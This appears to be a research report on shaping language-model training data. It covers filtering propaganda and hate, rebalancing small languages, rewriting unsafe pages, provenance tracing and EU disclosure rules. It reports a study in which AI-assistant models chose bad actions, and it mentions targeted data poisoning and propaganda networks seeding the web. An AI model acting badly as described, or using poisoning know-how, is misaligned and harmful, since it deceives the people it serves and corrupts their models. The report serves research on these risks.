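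The topic filter is much harder to defend because it selects by subject, not opinion. It would delete a patriotic essay from Moscow, but also an exiled journalist's report on the war, a Ukrainian's diary in Russian, and a page of advice for gay teenagers in Riga's Russian-speaking community. Russian law is meant to silence writers like the last three. The filter also leaves the model with very little Russian text on LGBT subjects, which is close to the law's purpose.

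Bergmanis and colleagues say that the other languages in their corpus come from places where people can express a range of views. That is true of most of them, but Turkish is one of the 34 languages, and Turkey ranks low for press freedom. A developer in Moscow could use the same steps to delete Western writing on war and history, and justify it in a similar way.

It is unknown whether the filter worked, because Bergmanis and colleagues could not afford to train a second model without it and have not tested the existing one for political bias. They accept that the filter may have removed some public discussion from forums, and warn that the model may still repeat Russian propaganda. A narrower version would keep the four topics and delete only documents that share long passages with known state articles, which is how Waight and colleagues identified official text in Chinese. That would spare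 the diary and the advice page, but someone would first have to collect the state articles.

### Giving scarce text more weight

TildeOpen is also a test of rebalancing. Its corpus contains about 397 billion tokens of English, under 10 billion of Latvian and 0.3 billion of Irish. Bergmanis and colleagues repeated the text of small languages up to about 2.5 times and varied the mixture during training. All languages had roughly equal shares in the first 7.5 per cent and the last 25 per cent of training, and the larger languages had larger shares in between.

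Two professional editors for each language marked errors in texts by TildeOpen and two models of similar size, EuroLLM and Google's Gemma 2. In Latvian, TildeOpen made fewer than one error per 100 words, EuroLLM about three and Gemma 2 almost ten. In Estonian, TildeOpen made a little over half as many errors as EuroLLM. The samples were small, between about 2,000 and 4,000 words per model, but the tenfold difference between TildeOpen and Gemma 2 in Latvian is unlikely to be due to chance. It is less certain how much the rebalancing contributed, since the models differ in many other ways.

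Fluency did not bring more knowledge. TildeOpen answered 66.6 per cent of questions from European school exams correctly, compared with 71.2 per cent for Gemma 2, although it beat EuroLLM and another European model. Repeating the same Latvian pages in training improves a model's written Latvian but adds no new facts to the training data.

There is also a limit to how far repetition can go. If text about a group makes up a share *s* of the corpus and the developer repeats it *w* times, its new share is

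*ws* / (*ws* + 1 − *s*).

Repeating text 2.5 times raises its share from 2 per cent to 4.9 per cent, and reaching 20 per cent would take more than 12 repetitions. Earlier work cited by Mohri and colleagues found that repeated text becomes less useful after about four passes, and Bergmanis and colleagues stayed at 2.5 partly because models start to memorise text they see more often. Post-training and sampling can then reduce the share in the model's answers.

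Filling larger gaps requires new text, which developers can license from publishers or obtain from the communities concerned. Payment might restore text from the public broadcasters whose pages have largely disappeared from recent crawls. Luo speakers assembling a collection could include the Kisumu library's page even if no crawler had found it, and the collection's writers would have agreed to take part.

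There is little evidence yet of how collections of public-domain and openly licensed text affect a model's answers. TildeOpen used one such collection, the Common Pile, but mixed it with ordinary web corpora, so its results cannot be attributed to the licensed text. Using licensed text wouldn't necessarily make a model less toxic, either. The experiment with the Pile suggests that adding books would make a model more knowledgeable but also more toxic.

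TildeOpen is a project devoted to small languages, but it does not cover Welsh, Basque, Catalan or Galician because the team thought there was too little good text in them. It also leaves out Greek, Armenian and Georgian because their separate alphabets would have complicated the work.

### Labelling and rewriting hostile text

A developer can add the context that a reader would have had on the original site to a hostile page instead of deleting it. Maini and colleagues did this by having a language model rewrite moderately unsafe web pages as lessons, podcasts or conversations that explain what is wrong with the original. They turned the worst pages into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and turned those dialogues into short moral lessons.

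The test again measured how often a model complied with harmful requests after training on maths problems. With safe text alone, the rate was 43.8 per cent. Adding the rewritten pages reduced it to 33.6 per cent, adding the refusals reduced it to 25.1 per cent, and adding the moral lessons reduced it to 20 per cent. The refusals closely resemble the test, so the reduction from adding them may reflect little more than early training for it.

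Warning tags brought the largest improvement. Maini and colleagues inserted a special marker at random in about 5 per cent of positions in unsafe passages, and devised a way of generating text that discards the continuations most likely to lead to the marker. Compliance fell to about 8 per cent when the tags were added in pretraining, compared with about 30 per cent when they were introduced only in later training. Of these methods, tagging also comes closest to labelling extremist text instead of deleting it, because it leaves the original wording in place.

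Rewriting can make text gentler but remove important facts. One of Maini's examples starts from the caption of a postcard showing the lynching of three Black men in Duluth, Minnesota, in 1920. The caption adds that such postcards were popular souvenirs. In the rewritten version, a child asks about "people hanging from trees" and a parent explains that some people did very hurtful things long ago. The opening of this conversation doesn't identify the victims or mention the town, the year or the souvenir trade. A model can learn from it that lynching was wrong, but not what happened or how openly people celebrated it.

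*Detoxification for LLM* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a different way of rewriting hateful text, which tries to preserve its meaning. One language model rewrites each sentence while a second, trained on hate speech, identifies words to avoid. The program produces several versions and keeps the one that best combines low toxicity with similarity to the original.

After further training on the rewritten text, the older model GPT2-XL produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts for 18 per cent of prompts, down from 42 per cent. If all prompts carried equal risk, the rate per attempt would have fallen from about 2.2 to 0.8 per cent. The same toxicity classifier chose the rewritten sentences and scored the results, which may make the method look more effective than it is. Shao and colleagues did not pretrain a model on rewritten text, so the test shows little about the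 effect of cleaning a whole corpus this way.

Preserving the meaning is the wrong goal when rewriting extremist text. If the original claims in crude language that Muslims are replacing Europeans, a polite rewrite that keeps the meaning makes the same claim in the tone of a newspaper column. The developer would then be producing "mainstreaming" text in bulk.

### An experiment to choose among the remedies

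These studies used different corpora, models and tests, so we can't use their results to rank the remedies. A direct comparison would require preparing one corpus in four ways, training a model on each version, and giving all four models the same post-training.

| Treatment | What the developer does with the disputed text |
| --- | --- |
| Removal | Deletes all of it and fills the space with other documents on the same subjects |
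| Keeping | Leaves it as it is |
| Targeted exclusion | Deletes only documents from a published list of outlets, and replaces them in the same way |
| Rebalancing with context | Labels it and adds text by and about the people it attacks, in place of ordinary pages |

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on text about AI systems. They pretrained four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters. One was trained on an ordinary corpus and one on a corpus with most of its text about AI removed. For the other two, about 1 per cent of the training text was invented documents, which showed AI systems behaving well in one model's data and badly in the other's. The researchers then asked each model, acting as an AI assistant, to choose between a good and a bad action.

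Before post-training, the ordinary model chose the bad action 45 per cent of the time. Deleting text about AI from the training data reduced this to 31 per cent, and adding good examples reduced it to 9 per cent. After identical post-training, and with an instruction to behave well, the ordinary model still chose the bad action 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the model trained on good examples. The model trained on extra bad examples ended up slightly better than the ordinary one, which resembles the 4chan result.

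Adding text therefore did more than removing it in this case, but it may not work as well for prejudice. The invented documents described how an AI assistant acts, and the model played that role in the test. A few billion tokens of fair writing about Muslims would have to compete with all the other associations with Muslims in the corpus.

The proposed comparison would need separate scores for hostility, omission and knowledge of extremism. To measure hostility, researchers could use neutral prompts with personal names as well as group names, and have experts on extremism read the answers, since a toxicity classifier would miss politely worded hostility. To measure omission, they could compare who appears in each model's answers with who appears in its training corpus. To test knowledge of extremism, they could ask each model to recognise an unlabelled extremist essay and to explain what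 a conspiracy theory claims and why it is false.

The prompts would have to focus on data voids, because hostile text is too rare to change an average over general questions. Each of Tice's training runs took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip. Four treatments with three runs each would take 240,000 hours. Separating the effect of the labels from the effect of the added text would require three more runs.

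The same treatment may not score best on all three measures. Removing text could produce the model that is least hostile but also least able to recognise extremist writing. That might be acceptable in a homework helper but not in a tool for moderators.

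## What provenance tracking can show

A developer who wants to delete, label or outweigh a publisher's text first has to find it. This requires provenance, the record of where a piece of training text came from and what happened to it before it entered the corpus. Researchers use the word for records of a dataset's sources and licences, for links between an answer and matching training text, and for estimates of which documents influenced an answer. A developer with excellent records may still be unable to explain why a model gave a particular answer.

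### Records of sources and licences

The best-known form of record is the datasheet, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2021). A dataset's makers answer standard questions about why they built it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, and which uses they advise against. This works well for a few thousand hand-picked documents. For a web corpus, the makers can accurately give the source as "104 crawls from Common Crawl" without saying whether it includes pages from Stormfront.

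The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, audits datasets that other people made. In 2023 it traced more than 1,800 text datasets, mostly for post-training, and found that popular hosting sites gave no licence for over 70 per cent of them. A licence specifies who may copy a text, which has little to do with whether the text is hostile or one-sided. A corpus with a licence for every text could still contain a great deal of state news, because governments willingly distribute it for free.

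Records are more useful when attached to each document. Dolma's metadata includes the web domain of each page, so a developer could restore some of the context that text extraction discards, for example by putting that domain at the top of the page's text during training.

### One answer and its matches

OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, links a model's answer to identical wording in its training data. The version described in *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) searches all 3.2 billion documents (4.6 trillion tokens) used to train the model OLMo 2, including its post-training data.

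*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) follows an answer about the singer Celine Dion through OLMoTrace. The tool splits the answer into tokens and, from the start of each word, looks for the longest run of tokens that appears word for word in the training data. The search is fast because the tool's makers have sorted every position in the corpus alphabetically by the text that follows, so halving the list about 40 times is enough to find any phrase. The tool then drops any run that lies inside a longer one. The matches in the Dion answer include "Charlemagne, Quebec, Canada, Dion began" and "Her career took off when she won the 1988".

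OLMoTrace keeps the matches made up of the rarest words, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer. It fetches up to ten documents for each, merges overlapping matches, and ranks the documents by how much vocabulary they share with the question and answer. Tracing an answer takes about four and a half seconds on average. For most web documents, the user can see the original URL.

Many pages, including one about a tennis player, could contain "Her career took off when she won the 1988". If hundreds of pages contain a phrase, the tool shows ten of them at random, and deleting any one page would probably not change the answer. The model may also have put a common phrase together without learning it from any of these pages. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat a match as a cause of the answer, or even as evidence for it. GPT-4o rated only 63 per cent of the documents that the tool ranked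 first as relevant to the exchange.

A long match on unusual wording is much better evidence. One example is the 2015 Chinese news report that three models continued with the correct interest rates. Matching can therefore detect a model reciting propaganda, but it is weak on paraphrase. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on passages of seven tokens. On passages longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 points lower than another method on a measure of how high the true source ranked. Each changed name had broken the match into short pieces that many documents share.

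*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied the tool to a model's moral judgements. Of the copied tokens, 86 per cent were in the model's intermediate reasoning, 12 per cent in its explanation and about 1 per cent in the verdict. A verdict is presumably only a word or two, so its share could hardly be larger. Its brevity also makes it hard to trace, because a word like "wrong" occurs in an enormous number of documents, and finding them does not explain why the model produced it.

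Omissions are harder still. If an answer on the history of Kisumu leaves out its Luo residents, there is no wording to look up.

### Estimating which documents mattered

Influence functions address cause more directly. They estimate how much an answer's probability would have risen or fallen if a given document had counted slightly more in training.

Suppose a model had only two parameters, and training on a document would raise the first by 2 and lower the second by 1. Suppose also that the answer becomes more probable when the parameters move in the direction (3, 1). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding them gives

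(2 × 3) + (−1 × 1) = 5.

The score is positive, so the document supported the answer. A document that moved the parameters by (−1, 2) would score −1 and count slightly against the answer.

The full formula adds a correction, *H*, for how the model's error curves as the parameters change together:

influence ≈ *a* · *H*⁻¹*d*,

where *d* is the direction in which the document moves the parameters and *a* is the direction that favours the answer. For a model with 8 billion parameters, *H* has 64 billion billion entries, so every practical method approximates it.

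In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) built such a method, TrackStar, and applied it to a model of that size trained on C4. Even after they shortened the record for each passage to 65,536 numbers, the index took up 87 terabytes. They then searched all 365 million passages in C4 for the ones that best supported each of 5,415 facts, such as the country where Carleton College is located.

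The text that most influences a model's answer often doesn't state the relevant fact. An ordinary keyword search was much better than TrackStar at finding passages that stated the fact. But when the researchers trained the finished model for one more step on a single retrieved passage, TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 2.11 percentage points, compared with 0.83 for those from the keyword search.

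Some of the influential passages were about a different subject. The top passage for the home country of the Munich Symphony Orchestra was about an orchestra in Amsterdam. The top passage for the place where Alemayehu Shumye died was about another person with the same first name. Chang and colleagues suggest that the model was guessing from associations between names and nationalities. Stereotypes may work in the same way. If a model gives a character called Nompilo a life of hardship, the most influential documents may be ordinary pages about other people with Zulu names, which a reviewer would not think to remove.

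The extra training step measures the effect of having a model read a passage again at the end of training. Leaving the passage out from the beginning might have a different effect. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) stress in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* that an estimate made for one kind of change to the data does not justify another kind.

In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on a billion tokens of web text, scored each document's influence on toxic output, deleted the highest-scoring documents and trained the model again from scratch. Deleting up to a tenth of the documents reduced toxicity by at most 10 per cent. Deleting half reduced it by 33 per cent, but the model became clearly worse at predicting text.

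The high-scoring documents were full of ordinary words such as "the", which occur in toxic and harmless text alike, and a long document might contain only a few toxic words. Coalson and colleagues therefore subtracted each token's influence on harmless text and scored single tokens instead of documents. They then trained models to avoid the worst 2 per cent of tokens, which cut toxicity by up to a factor of ten with little loss of fluency. As Matlin and colleagues point out, nobody has shown that anything learned from the selected tokens holds for another corpus, or that the method beats a classifier that needs little computation, once the computation used to find the tokens is included.

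Scoring a billion tokens took 7.5 hours on an H100 chip, even though the model doing the scoring had only 160 million parameters. At that rate, the 5.93 trillion tokens in Dolma 3's training mixture would take about 44,000 hours, more than twice as long as one of the training runs in the experiment by Tice and colleagues. A large developer could afford this, but outsiders could not do it without the corpus and the model.

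### Whether a domain name identifies harmful text

Checking web addresses takes much less work. Nikolaev and Mattheis looked up the domains of the documents that Mattheis had judged extremist or hateful, and counted how many documents of any kind each domain had supplied to their sample of 200,000. Of the 15 domains they list, 13 supplied one or two documents, and the other two supplied three and four. They conclude that such statistics have only limited value for screening.

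The counts are low partly because the sample is small. It contains about one in 25,000 of Dolma's 5 billion documents, so a site with 1,000 pages in the corpus had a 4 per cent chance of appearing. A domain that appears once might have 50 pages in the corpus or 50,000.

Nikolaev and Mattheis checked the harassment forum Kiwi Farms separately, because they knew it was in the corpus, and found five documents. Scaled up to all of Dolma, that is about 125,000 documents, though with a count of only five, the true figure could plausibly be from 40,000 to 290,000. Blocklisting the forum's two addresses would have removed them. This is a good argument for blocking the few sites that are both notorious and large.

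The names on the list show why the method can do little more than this. A couple are white nationalist sites. The others include a think tank, an Israeli news site, a parody encyclopedia, and an archive of leaked chats that investigators published to document extremist groups. One is a service that hosts anyone's email newsletters, and four are blogs on Blogspot or WordPress. Blocking all of Blogspot to remove three blogs would be far too broad, so a filter would have to identify the individual blog, and often the individual page.

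State propaganda raises the same problem. Only 12 per cent of the documents that Waight and colleagues matched to Chinese official news came from a known government or news site. In *SWARM*, Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026) tested domain blocklists on Russian narratives. They searched for 20 recurring claims in nine languages on four search engines, using a loaded and a neutral wording of each. Trained coders judged that 388 of the 2,183 pages they assessed supported the claim in question.

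The researchers compared a blocklist, merged from four public lists of propaganda sites, with several classifiers and language models. The table shows the results for the blocklist and the best model, GPT-5.4, when it read pages in their original language. The page counts are estimates based on the published rates.

| | Blocklist | GPT-5.4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supporting pages found, of 388 | 137 | 272 |
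| Other pages flagged by mistake | 180 | 86 |
| Precision (share of flagged pages that support the claim) | 0.43 | 0.76 |
| Recall (share of supporting pages found) | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| F1 | 0.39 | 0.73 |

F1 combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

For GPT-5.4, F1 is 2 × 0.76 × 0.70 ÷ (0.76 + 0.70) = 0.73. F1 is low when either precision or recall is low. A filter that flagged everything would find all 388 pages, but its precision would be 0.18 and its F1 only 0.30.

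An F1 of 0.73 on search results does not apply to a training corpus, where supporting pages are much rarer. GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged about 4.8 per cent of the pages that did not support a claim. If 100 pages in a set of 10,000 supported a claim, the same error rates would correctly flag 70 of them and wrongly flag about 475 others. The real result should be better, because most pages in a corpus are unrelated to the subject, but a developer who deleted every flagged page could easily delete more neutral reporting than propaganda.

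Of the 251 supporting pages that the blocklist missed, 69 per cent were on the sites of mainstream news outlets, governments, international organisations or fact-checkers. One, a commentary in the German daily *taz*, argued that sanctions were hurting Europe more than Russia. Tonneau and colleagues take such cases as proof that a page's source does not indicate its content.

They are right about that, but not all of the blocklist's misses are failures. The 20 claims include that the United States seeks global dominance and that European foreign policy has double standards, and many people who detest the Kremlin believe both. The coders agreed only moderately, scoring 0.54 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A developer who worries about governments flooding the web has little reason to delete a German columnist's opinion, which the blocklist doesn't remove. But someone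 who wants to know what a model will learn about sanctions would need to count that opinion.

### What the law requires developers to publish

Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers of models on the market before that date have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, has been able to enforce the rule since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

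The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires developers to name the large public datasets they used, describe the text they scraped and the crawlers that collected it, and explain how they removed illegal content. They must also list the top 10 per cent of scraped domains by amount of content. Smaller companies can list the top 5 per cent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

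A list of the top 10 per cent of C4's 15.7 million domains would have about 1.6 million names, including Breitbart, RT and Stormfront. Kiwi Farms would probably be on it too, because it supplied about six times as much text as the average domain. A small company's list of 1,000 domains would include Breitbart and RT but not Stormfront.

But the template asks for names in the form "example.com", so a white nationalist blog on Blogspot would appear only as "blogspot.com". Developers do not have to disclose what share of the data came from each source, so a reader could learn that RT was in the corpus but not how many pages it supplied. The list also covers only pages that the developer scraped or had someone scrape, so a developer that relied on Common Crawl could apparently just name the archive as a public dataset. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models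 sparks confusion* that the template does not settle whether the 10 per cent rule applies to text, images and video separately or together.

The mandatory sections of the summary don't cover live search, although the European Commission acknowledges that fetched text may significantly influence a model's answers. Even a perfect summary would therefore not have shown where a chatbot got the false claim that Volnoye had been captured.

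California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires a "high-level summary" of the datasets behind generative AI systems released since 2022. The summary must cover the datasets' sources or owners, their approximate size, when the developer collected them, whether they include copyrighted or personal material, and how the developer cleaned them. The law does not require a list of websites and sets no fine of its own.

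### What developers have published in Europe

The largest developers published nothing in the EU's format for months. OpenAI, Google and xAI still had not used it in March 2026, according to the Tech Policy Press article *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* suggests that companies were delaying until enforcement began, each waiting for another to publish first.

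That explanation fits the later rise in the number of summaries. AIAL, a research group in Dublin that grades them, had found 39 by 7 August 2026, days after the AI Office gained its powers, and 80 by early December. It also listed 46 models that it thinks need a summary and lack one, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6. The grades below, from AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, run from A+ to F and reflect the group's own judgement of each summary.

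| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | C | C |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |

The two developers with the best grades in the table are small or publicly backed, so disclosure does not seem to require great resources. Far more people use the other five developers' models.

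In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), AIAL reports that no developer had named the specific websites it crawled, even though the template asks for them. Most developers said they used Common Crawl without saying which crawls. If they had named the crawls, an outsider could check whether those crawls included Stormfront or Xinhua. This would show what data the developer started with, but not what its filters removed.

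An outsider reading the August summaries therefore could not have told whether any of the leading models was trained on extremist or state-controlled sources. AIAL says the AI Office is now investigating compliance. A decision that the list of domains is compulsory would do more to help outsiders identify such sources than any improvement in tracing tools.

### Why developers keep their sources secret

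Developers regard their choice of data as a trade secret, and the EU partly accepts this. The European Commission allows them to withhold the exact mixture and how they curate it. Most of the commercial value probably lies in these details, because competitors crawl much the same web. Dolma 3's makers spent their effort on filters and proportions, which a list of domains would not reveal.

Another reason is legal exposure. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 over the alleged scraping of its users' comments, and AIAL found nothing about scraped domains in Anthropic's summary. A company facing such a claim has an obvious motive to disclose little. But the law exists partly to let copyright holders find out who used their work, so the risk of a lawsuit is a poor argument for an exemption. That risk better supports giving researchers confidential access to the full list, so that they can count extremist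 and state-controlled sources without giving every potential claimant evidence.

Disclosure might also help people who want to manipulate models. Matlin and colleagues warn that maps of which sources influence a model could guide targeted poisoning. The risk depends on how detailed the disclosure is. A list of a million domains would add little risk, since anyone can already search Common Crawl, and the Pravda network grew without any developer's list. A ranking of the pages that most affect what a model says about Ukraine would be much more useful to a propagandist, especially if some of those pages had open comment sections. That is a reason to keep influence estimates private.
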